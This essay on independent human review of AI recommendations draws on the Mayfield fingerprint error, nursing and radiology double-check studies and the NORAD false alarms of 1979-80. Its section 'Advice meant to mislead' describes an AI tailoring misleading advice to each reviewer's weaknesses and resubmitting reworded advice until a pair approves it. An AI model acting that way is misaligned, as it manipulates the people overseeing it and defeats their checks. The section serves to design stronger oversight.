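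Wrong recommendations are rare, and the utility may never learn about some of them, so it would need to plant some, as it would to test how independent its engineers are. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. The utility could add a few wrong recommendations to the queue each month, stop any that both engineers approved from reaching the pumps, and tell each engineer which ones they had missed. It would also have to count the good recommendations each engineer refused, because otherwise an engineer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

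## What the second reviewer is allowed to see

Making reviewers answerable gives them a reason to look carefully, but even a careful reviewer can go wrong if somebody has already told them what they should find. The second reviewer knows the first one's conclusion in a primed check but not in a blind check.

A nurse who holds up a syringe and says "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" primes her colleague to expect that dose, according to *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. In a blind check of a chemotherapy dose, a pharmacist calculates the dose and prepares the syringe. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the doctor's order before comparing it with the pharmacist's.

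Fingerprint examiners at the FBI relied on primed checks until 2004, when several of them agreed on the wrong man.

### How four examiners identified Brandon Mayfield

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators nearby and sent the FBI images of the fingerprints on it. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features of one print and ran a computer search of a database covering more than 47 million people. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list of 20 candidates it returned, and Green concluded that the print was his.

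FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. John Massey, a retired examiner working under contract, already knew Green's conclusion when he confirmed it. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, then looked over their results and agreed. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI's laboratory staff told colleagues that they were "absolutely confident", although they had not asked the Spanish for their reasons.

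The FBI arrested Mayfield in May as a material witness, someone the authorities may detain because they want his testimony. Kenneth Moses, an outside examiner chosen by Mayfield's lawyers and appointed by the court, also decided that the print was Mayfield's. About two weeks after the arrest, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody.

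The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigated the error and found no intentional misconduct. The resulting report, *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, distinguishes several causes, and a blind second check would have helped with some more than others.

### A search that finds the best impostor

Up to ten features of the print on the bag matched the positions of features on both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. No published example of similar prints from different people had shown more than eight or nine. Moses said afterwards that he had never seen or read of two people sharing eight, which many laboratories treated as enough for an identification.

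The computer search made such a coincidence much more likely. It returns the prints that most resemble the one from the crime scene, so if the true source is not on file, it returns the most similar wrong ones. Suppose that one print in 100 million looked enough like the print on the bag to fool an examiner. Detectives who compared the bag with one suspect's ten fingers would almost never come across it, but a database of 470 million prints would contain four or five. (The one in 100 million is invented.)

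A member of a board that investigated mistaken identifications told the inspector general that he had seen 25 to 30 of them in 14 years, and that all but one had begun with a computer search. This would be stronger evidence if he had also known how many correct identifications began with a computer search.

An AI adviser that considers many possible answers creates a similar risk. If the water utility's system searches thousands of past incidents to explain an odd reading, the closest match may fit very well and still be the wrong explanation.

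### Reasoning backwards from the candidate

Fingerprint examiners are supposed to study the unclear print from the crime scene before comparing it with a known one. After Green saw Mayfield's print, he changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked, each time to fit Mayfield's print better. Daoud's prints later showed that Green's first reading had been right for four of the five.

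Green eventually charted 15 points of agreement. Five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurred patches where Green saw details he had already seen in Mayfield's print.

He and Wieners also explained away the differences. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield at all, so they decided it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person. They put other differences down to the finger slipping or twisting. The inspector general found each explanation plausible on its own, but thought there were too many to accept together.

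A second examiner who compared the same two prints without knowing Green's conclusion would still have seen the ten genuine similarities. The five imaginary ones came from Green's reading, and the second examiner might well not have repeated them or accepted the same excuses for the differences.

### Whether knowing the answer tainted the check

The FBI brought in seven outside fingerprint experts, who met for two days in June 2004. They blamed an incomplete first analysis, and several said the examiners had disregarded important differences. The inspector general largely agreed. The panel also thought that faith in the computer search had biased Green, but the inspector general disagreed. His reasons were that the search had offered 20 candidates rather than one, and that Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match.

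The panel and the inspector general also differed on the second check. The panel said that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the examinations by Massey and Wieners, but the inspector general did not find enough evidence of this in Massey's case. Massey had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on screen images, and he did not depend on Green for work or promotion. But he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, so nobody could establish how he reached his conclusion.

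Moses was independent of the FBI laboratory, but he knew what it had concluded, and this primed his check. He later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". This weakens the inspector general's further argument that Moses made the same mistake despite having no reason to please the FBI.

Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him. The inspector general drew few conclusions about the FBI's procedure from this, because Wieners was not the formal verifier. But the last person to sign is often a manager who, like Wieners, reads the conclusions of trusted staff.

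Priming does not guarantee agreement. Green prepared charts for the Spanish police within days of his identification, and the police still disagreed. One of their main objections was that the ridges at the bottom of the print curved upward, while Mayfield's were flat or slightly mounded.

FBI verifiers very rarely refused to confirm an identification. Wieners had run the unit since 2001, and in thousands of identifications no dispute between an examiner and a verifier had reached him. The inspector general saw two possible reasons: the first examiners may have been cautious because they expected a check, or the check may not have been catching many errors. The second was easier to believe because, if a verifier declined to confirm an identification, a supervisor could choose another verifier without recording the refusal.

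Facts about a case can also bias a reviewer. The laboratory's examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they identified him, but by the time the Spanish objected, they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners said that they might have looked again more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing machine advertisements. The inspector general concluded that knowing these facts about Mayfield probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider, although the facts had no bearing on whether the fingerprint ridges matched.

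### Decoys and blind verification

If examiners send only their identifications for checking, the verifier knows that the first examiner thinks the two prints match, even when that examiner's name and notes are hidden. Mixing in decoys, which look like the other cases but contain no match, removes that clue.

The inspector general's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* describes the FBI's first plan, which called for one blind verification in each report. Each package would include a decoy, and up to 10% of packages would contain no match.

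The inspector general supported decoys but found flaws in the plan. Verifiers would recognize the blind package because it would come first and would be the only one with two unmarked photographs of crime-scene prints. They could then be less careful with the rest. The inspector general recommended putting non-matches into a small percentage of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them. One consultant warned that convincing non-matches are hard to find, and that a verifier could spot easy ones with a quick look.

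The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) explains that the FBI announced it would use decoys but later dropped the idea because its staff found them difficult and time-consuming to make. By then, the laboratory used blind verification when a case rested on a conclusion about a single print. These checks included cases in which the first examiner had excluded the suspect or reached no conclusion, so verifiers regularly received real non-matches.

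A supervisor chose the blind verifier from a different team, because someone there was less likely to have overheard talk about the case. The verifier received an unmarked photograph of the crime-scene print. The known prints also came as photographs, because images from the search system would have revealed that the computer had proposed the match. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess what the first examiner had concluded. Other identifications still received an ordinary check by someone who knew that conclusion.

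The FBI also required examiners to finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known print. Anything they noticed later had to go on a second photograph. A verifier could then see if an examiner had changed five of seven features, as Green had.

When two examiners disagreed, the FBI had them exchange notes and discuss the case, with managers stepping in if they could not settle it. The inspector general had preferred to start again with new examiners, because a verifier might be "talked into" agreeing. The FBI kept the discussion but required a written record of each dispute and a blind check of any identification that resulted. By 2011 every examiner interviewed had been through at least a few disagreements, which suggests that the check had begun to stop some conclusions from going through, though the evidence comes only from the staff's own accounts.

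An FBI study gives some support to blind checks. Examiners' accuracy was 99.8% for identifications and 85% for exclusions. When other examiners judged the same prints separately, they caught every false identification and most of the missed identifications. But the false identifications were evidently individual mistakes, whereas four people were wrong about the print in the Mayfield case. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how well a blind check would work in a case like that.

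The water utility could copy the FBI's substitute for decoys with little extra work. If the second engineer sees only the recommendations that the first has approved, she knows his answer before she starts. With the error rates used earlier, the first engineer rejects 65 of the 1,000 recommendations, 16 bad and 49 good. Sending her those as well would add about 7% to her work, and she could no longer assume that he had approved what she was reading.

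### How often a required check is independent

Hospitals have told nurses for decades to double-check high-risk drugs. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) sent observers to follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. The nurses made an independent check for 36 of those doses, or 1.0%, and a primed check for 92.5%. For the rest they made an incomplete check or none.

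The hospital was doing very well by the usual measure of compliance. But where policy required double-checking, the observers found no significant link between doing it and making fewer errors. Nurses skipped the check for only 231 doses, so the estimate is imprecise and compatible with either a useful reduction in errors or a modest increase. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

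Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which policy did not require it, and errors were less likely on those doses. A nurse who asks for a check voluntarily may have a particular doubt in mind, which gives her colleague something specific to look for. The difference may also arise because careful nurses ask for more checks.

Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. Many staff also don't see why the two checks should be independent. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to check together.

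Most earlier research is of little help on this point. Only three of the 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

### Experiments on independent and joint checking

A randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested properly independent checks. In simulated wards, 82 nurses gave drugs with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second nurse who checked separately. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. If the nurses in each pair had missed errors independently at the single nurses' rate, the pairs would have caught about 89%, so they achieved roughly half of that gain.

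Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair, a sign of social loafing. Hiding the first answer therefore does not stop the first reviewer from relying on the second.

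In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues asked 198 participants, working in pairs, to spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Nobody worked alone, so the study does not show whether either method is more accurate than a single checker. Participants did better when they only had to match one item against another than when they had to analyse and combine information. Analysing and combining information is closer to what an engineer does with AI advice.

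A second reviewer who sees the first one's results also learns how good the first reviewer is. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) describes an experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person could see that the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

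In Cymek's study of simulated mammograms, the second inspector still helped after seeing the first inspector's marks, perhaps because the first missed many of the targets. Seeing a colleague's answer is probably riskier when that colleague is nearly always right. The same would apply to an AI system whose advice has been good for months.

Reviewers who check blind can still share what they have noticed. At the utility, the software could hide each engineer's decision and reasons until both had recorded theirs, and the engineers could then discuss them.

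### A check that is blind to the colleague but not to the machine

The FBI's blind verifier does not know what the first examiner concluded, or that a computer proposed the match. But the verifier still receives the one print that the computer picked out of hundreds of millions because it resembled the print from the crime scene. If that print belongs to an innocent person, as it did in the Mayfield case, the verifier will see the same resemblance that the first examiner saw.

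ISMP similarly distinguishes two kinds of error. A second person will rarely repeat an error that arises within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic. But even independent checkers often miss errors caused by their surroundings, such as a confusing label, because both see the same label.

At the water utility, the software can hide the first engineer's decision from the second, but both engineers still see the AI's recommendation and are primed by it.

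The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* gives a rough idea of how much it could matter whether reviewers see the AI's output. Of the five defects the robot missed, people who saw its marks missed 1.7 on average, and people working alone missed 0.8. If two people saw the marks but not each other's findings, and their misses were independent, together they would miss an average of 0.58, only slightly better than one person without the marks. If their misses had a correlation of 0.25, they would miss 0.86, which is no better than that one person. The comparison covers only the defects that the robot missed, and its marks were correct on all the others.

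## When every reviewer relies on the same AI

If both engineers at the water utility trust the AI, they will tend to miss the same errors in its output, even if neither knows what the other decided. This is a common-cause failure, but an AI adviser is a more complicated cause than a flood or a drifted sensor because it also supplies the argument, selects the evidence and answers questions about its own advice.

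### How one adviser misleads several people

People are influenced more by a recommendation that comes with reasons than by one without them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who saw an AI's answers to moral questions, with justifications, conformed about as often as people who faced a human majority. Answers without justifications had little influence. Moral questions rarely have a provable answer, so this experiment measured how much the AI influenced people, not whether it led them into error. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment closer to a reviewer's job, in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations whether or not they were correct. It also cites work in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking was worth the effort. According to *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024), teams also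 pick up an AI's phrases, which continue to shape what the team pays attention to after the AI has gone.

The AI also influences what reviewers look at. Suppose its recommendation to cut the chlorine dose cites the sensor reading and the flow rate but omits a maintenance note that the sensor's calibration is overdue. Nothing on the screen is false, and neither engineer notices the omission. Discussing the recommendation may not help. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang and Li studied groups who used AI to judge offenders' risk of reoffending. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* that many of these groups began by discussing topics related to the AI's recommendation.

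Reviewers in the same organisation also share an experience of the AI. If its advice has been sound for months, both relax at about the same time. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, tested this complacency in 239 people making criminal justice decisions. They induced it by showing people a series of correct AI decisions, and those people then performed poorly when the AI erred.

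Finally, two engineers may each check a recommendation by asking the AI whether it is right. Suppose the AI confirms one third of its wrong recommendations when asked, and each engineer approves half of those and 5% of the rest. Each engineer then approves a fifth of the wrong recommendations, the same rate as in the earlier calculations. But the AI misleads both engineers about the same recommendations, so together they let through an average of 1.7 out of 20 wrong recommendations instead of 0.8. Asking another company's model would help less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

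### Why the remaining errors are the hard ones

A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested this with face recognition. Reviewers looked at pairs of photographs of different people that one of four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. They could catch such errors, but caught fewer when the algorithm ran at a stricter security setting. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, and those that remain are presumably the pairs that look most alike.

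In the earlier example with 10 blatant errors and 10 subtle ones, one engineer let through 4 errors and two let through 1.6. If the developer eliminates the blatant errors, those figures stay the same, because the engineers already caught all the blatant ones. The engineers also see half as many errors, and may start to expect none.

An AI's mistakes may also be hard to spot because people make the same ones. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate in view. They gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these matched their own initial errors. Two engineers with the same misconception could each take the AI's agreement as confirmation.

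Language models learn largely from what people write, so they may well share people's misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models with human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the forecasters' biases across five subject areas closely resembled the models'. With only five areas, the resemblance could be due to chance, though this is unlikely.

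### Whether shared advice makes judgements more alike

Generative AI seems to make people's ideas, designs and stories more alike, according to a meta-analysis of 19 studies covered in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Approving advice is a different activity, and the closest evidence on it comes from doctors who read scans with and without AI.

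Doctors often agree with each other more when they use the same AI. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72%. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, it rose from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61.

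Other studies found little change. Among the Singaporean radiologists in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, agreement rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, agreement was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. These radiologists gave almost identical scores with and without AI, so the software could hardly have made their scores more alike.

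More agreement is good if doctors are converging on the right answer, and in the ultrasound study they mostly were. Their accuracy, on a standard measure where guessing scores 50%, rose from 68.9% to 90.0%. But when the AI was wrong, which happened in 12% of cases, the doctors usually followed it, accepting 70% of its missed abnormalities and 76% of its false alarms. If two doctors each accepted 70% of the misses independently, both would accept the same miss 49% of the time. If their trust in the AI were correlated, this would happen more often.

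The most careful measurement of shared errors, however, found that people's mistakes overlapped less when they had AI help. In the first experiment of *Tool and Trainer?*, 336 medical novices judged whether nodules on 30 lung scans were malignant, some of them with an AI that was right about 25 of the scans. When a novice without AI misjudged a scan, an average of 47 of the 83 others in the group misjudged it too, compared with about 27 if their errors had been independent. Among novices who had AI help during the task, the average was 26, compared with about 20 for independent errors. Simulated committees of three novices without AI fell 5.1 percentage points short of what independent errors would have given them, while committees with AI fell 2.3 points short.

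The likely explanation is that almost everybody had misread certain scans, and the AI got most of those right. A shared adviser can therefore remove errors that people already had in common. Novices who had AI help only during training did not get this benefit. They became more accurate, but their committees fell 6.4 points short, perhaps because learning from the same annotated examples gave them the same blind spots.

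These averages cover all 30 scans, but a two-person rule is meant to catch errors like the ones the AI made on five of them. On those five, the novices who had AI only during the task rejected its classification two-thirds of the time. They did much better than the radiologists in the earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. It may have helped that the researchers told the novices the AI was not always right, and that the AI displayed a probability of cancer instead of a verdict, so a wrong answer could look uncertain.

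Research on forecasting gives a sense of how much a shared source increases shared errors, although the source there was other people, not AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Two members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. The teams may not have been random, so something else about their members could explain the difference. If the result holds for AI, two engineers who read the same output are more likely to make the same mistake than two who attended the same course. The effect of sharing a team was small compared with that of difficult questions. Any three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they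 would have been if their errors were independent.

Spiro looked for direct signs that AI had influenced forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2023 the crowd's forecasts had moved towards what AI models would have predicted, but no more than expected if both were approaching the truth. The study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and three months is a short time to form a habit of relying on AI. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

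### Two radiologists, one AI

Breast screening comes closest to a real two-person rule for AI advice. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference reviews the case. So if an AI labels a scan normal, both radiologists must in effect approve that advice for the woman to go home without further review.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. The system tagged the least suspicious scans as normal and alerted radiologists if they cleared a scan it rated highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the AI and 5.7 when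 neither did, without recalling more women for tests.

Both radiologists used the AI for 107,769 women and only one did for 152,970, but the published results combine the two groups, so they can't show whether pairs of radiologists missed more when both used the AI than when only one did.

The study does contain one hint of correlated trust. Among scans the AI tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women (13 per 100,000) when at least one reader used the AI, and 25 in 107,164 (23 per 100,000) when neither did. The normal tag may have made readers less watchful. Readers using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 on scans that had no label.

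There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The numbers are small, and radiologists could see the tags before choosing which software to use, so they may have moved worrying scans out of the AI group. In both groups, they sent about 5% of normal-tagged scans to a conference, which suggests they were still looking. Even if the whole difference came from misplaced trust, it would amount to about 16 missed cancers, while the alerts led to 204 diagnoses. The alerts came only after a radiologist had made a judgement, and radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts they saw.

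The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a programme in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. According to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the double-reading group. Interval cancers appear between screening rounds and include those that readers missed. An AI that routinely misled its readers would probably have raised the interval cancer rate.

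The question does not arise in other screening studies, because the radiologists could not see the AI's opinion when they first read the scans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* both used this design. No published study seems to have measured how often two people who can each refuse will approve the same wrong advice from the same AI. Estimates have to come from experiments on single reviewers and from assumptions about how strongly two reviewers' errors are correlated.

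### Overruling a machine and overruling a colleague

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader's marks came from an AI in about half the cases and from another radiologist in the rest. When the first reader was wrong, second readers were about twice as likely to overturn the AI's opinion as a colleague's.

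Second readers also corrected the AI more often when they knew it was an AI, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Their final decisions were still less accurate after an AI's reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), because the AI had raised more false alarms and they did not catch all of them.

This is encouraging for a lone reviewer who knows that the advice comes from a machine, but less so for the second person in a chain. If the first engineer at the utility approves a recommendation and passes it on, the second engineer sees a colleague's opinion, which people seem less willing to overturn. The approval form could reduce this problem by showing which sentences the AI wrote and which the first engineer wrote.

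### Advice meant to mislead

An AI's honest mistakes do not depend on who reviews them, so some pairs of engineers will be better placed than others to notice a given mistake. But an AI trying to get bad advice approved could choose advice its reviewers were unlikely to question, so they would no longer see a random mix of obvious and subtle errors.

Experiments show that current chatbots can change people's minds in conversation. Messages adapted to the individual were more persuasive in some experiments, but in others they did hardly better than one well-argued message for everybody. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* cites research in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its effect on them, so an engineer who sincerely reports that she made up her own mind may be mistaken. Most of this research involves strangers and short exchanges, whereas an AI adviser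 at a utility could have months of records of what each engineer accepts and rejects.

A system with that knowledge could present its case differently to each reviewer. The pair described earlier let through only 0.6 of the 20 errors because one follows the chemistry and the other goes by past operations, so they find different errors hard. If the system gave each engineer the version of the argument that exploits their weakness, each would miss 30% of all the errors, instead of 30% of only the ones they find hard. The pair would then let through 1.8 errors, three times as many. The engineers' different methods would no longer protect the utility, although the pair would still do much better than either engineer alone, who would let through 6.

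A misleading system might not need to persuade both people directly. If it convinced the first engineer, he would argue for the change himself, with the credibility of a colleague. Because he would be sincere, he would show none of the usual signs of a dishonest insider.

Repeated submissions are another weakness. Suppose that a pair approves a particular piece of bad advice only 4% of the time. If the system can reword the advice and submit it 20 times, and the attempts are independent, the pair has a 56% chance of eventually approving it. A single engineer who approves it 20% of the time has a 99% chance. The second engineer helps at every attempt, but the utility would gain more by recording refusals and showing them to whoever reviews the next version.

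The utility could also prevent tailoring by having the system produce one written recommendation and not letting either engineer question it privately. But an engineer's questions sometimes reveal an honest error. As a compromise, the utility could allow private questions but let each engineer read the other's exchange after both have recorded a decision. If the system had given them incompatible explanations for the same dose, that would be a strong warning sign.

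### Why the second person may help even so

A second signature still has value when both reviewers rely on the same AI, because bad advice takes effect only if both accept it, and people differ in how much they know and how readily they trust a machine. If one engineer in four habitually opens the raw data, a lone reviewer will do so for 25% of recommendations, and a random pair will include at least one person who does so for 44%.

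A second reviewer can help even when both reviewers see the same wrong AI suggestion. In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If two of them had judged independently, at least one would have been right about 70% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure would still have been 58%. Under a two-person rule, a disagreement stops the action until someone finds out who is right.

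People also catch many AI errors in practice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts grant when one side fails to respond. Reviewers relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. In the study of children's fractures, when most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. This shows that a refusal is worth taking seriously, but the count leaves out the times when most of them agreed with a wrong AI, so it doesn't show whether people refuse often enough.

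Discussion may help reviewers in ways that separate votes can't. Natali and colleagues gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that answered the first nine correctly and got six of the last ten wrong. Twenty-two students worked alone with the AI and the rest in teams of four. Students working alone finished with 69% of the answers right, and teams with 75% to 79%. The teams were also less likely to abandon a right answer because the AI gave a wrong one.

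The teams that talked before seeing the AI's answer were the most resistant to its errors, but they also rejected more of its good advice. These results come from a handful of teams, whose members had to settle on one answer and could not refuse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews a wider literature that fits these results, in which short discussions made small groups more accurate.

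The second person is useful even when they know nothing the first doesn't. While the first engineer waits for them, the laboratory may report a water sample or the sensor may behave oddly enough to attract attention. The second person is also a witness who has seen the recommendation and can describe it to an investigator if the first engineer cut corners or the AI's output was strange.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that having one algorithm make all the decisions in a field such as hiring or lending is less of a problem than critics suppose. But they consider many separate decisions about different people. The two engineers are reviewing a single decision, and the utility pays for the second opinion because it might differ from the first.

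### When the second approval counts

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether anyone could see the error. If a competent engineer could detect it from the screen or from memory, a second engineer gives the utility another chance to catch it, and correlated trust reduces that benefit but doesn't remove it. If the screen would mislead even an ideal reader, the limit that Dietrich and List described for jurors with the same evidence applies, and more signatures add almost nothing. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about reading eye photographs, where arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them.

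If two engineers each write down the dose they would choose before they see the AI's recommendation, they have something to compare it with. Otherwise, they mostly judge whether its argument sounds right, and a fluent explanation can easily sway that judgement. Writing down a dose first is likely to matter more as the AI's record improves, because people who expect it to be right have less reason to work the problem out themselves.

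When an AI gives advice meant to mislead, the critics are right if it can talk to each reviewer privately, learn from refusals and try again. The defenders are right if it gets only one attempt, in a text both engineers can read, and the engineers can refuse without having to justify themselves. An organisation largely controls which of these conditions apply.

Two signatures don't always represent two independent judgments. *AI information cascades*, a theoretical paper on people who consult similar models, explains that when many of them take the same action, an observer can't tell whether they had independent evidence or were repeating one AI's forecast. A rational observer would therefore give the agreement less weight and rely more on their own knowledge. A plant manager who receives a chlorine dose change signed by two engineers is in the same position. If both engineers consulted only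 the AI, the manager has just one opinion about the dose, which both engineers found convincing.

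## Giving reviewers separate evidence

If two engineers have both consulted only the AI, a third signature adds little, but a different source of information can add a lot. The United States has long applied this principle to detecting nuclear attacks. Launch crews check only that an order is genuine, while warning officers use two kinds of sensor to judge whether missiles are really coming.

### Two sensors that rely on different physics

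Satellites detect the heat of a missile's burning motor shortly after launch. Minutes later, ground radars can track the missile itself. Military planners call this dual phenomenology, because each source detects a different physical phenomenon. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described it as a fundamental part of the warning system's design and an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

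Both kinds of sensor make mistakes, but for different reasons. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a rocket flame to a satellite, but a radar does not track sunlight. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). In October 1979 another radar misidentified a falling piece of an old rocket as a missile. Neither object would have looked like a launch to a heat-sensing satellite, but a second radar of the same type might have made the same error. Littlewood and Miller described this favourable case for software, in which the inputs that defeat one method are easy for the other.

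### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, assesses warnings of attack on North America. Shortly before 9 a.m. on November 9, 1979, its computers showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike, as did displays at the Pentagon and a backup command post in Maryland, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how it had happened. Press reports said that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

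The attack on the screens looked realistic because it was designed to. Officers at several command posts saw the same picture, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real. They found the error by checking the raw satellite data and the radars around the country, none of which showed an attack. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. During the alert, at least ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard.

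A failed 46-cent computer chip caused the alarm of June 3, 1980. To test its communication lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines and, seconds later, 200.

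The command's officers also had a display that received data directly from the satellites and the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, and it showed no launches. When they telephoned NORAD, its staff had no sign of a launch. Air Force staff later gave Hart and Goldwater's investigation three reasons for concluding that the data were false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

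Only the first of these reasons would have helped in November 1979, when the simulated attack was coherent and appeared at several posts at once. Officers should not expect a fault to look random. The same applies to AI advice, because a language model's mistakes usually come in fluent, consistent prose.

During one of these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack, and soon raised the number of missiles to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the assistant called back to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits June better, as does the missile count of 2,200, which contains only 2s and zeros.

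The separate evidence did not stop people from acting on the false warning. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, so the crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. On June 3, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The bomber crews started their engines again on June 6, when NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault and the false warnings came back. Hart and Goldwater considered the bomber alert prudent, because the aircraft would have only minutes to escape a real attack and starting the engines did not commit anyone to war.

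Afterwards, the military told the duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the force. NORAD installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts. The command centres also opened a secure telephone line that could override false indications from the computers, according to a declassified document published by the National Security Archive. As with a bank's call-back, staff could use it to reach the people with the original information without going through the suspect channel.

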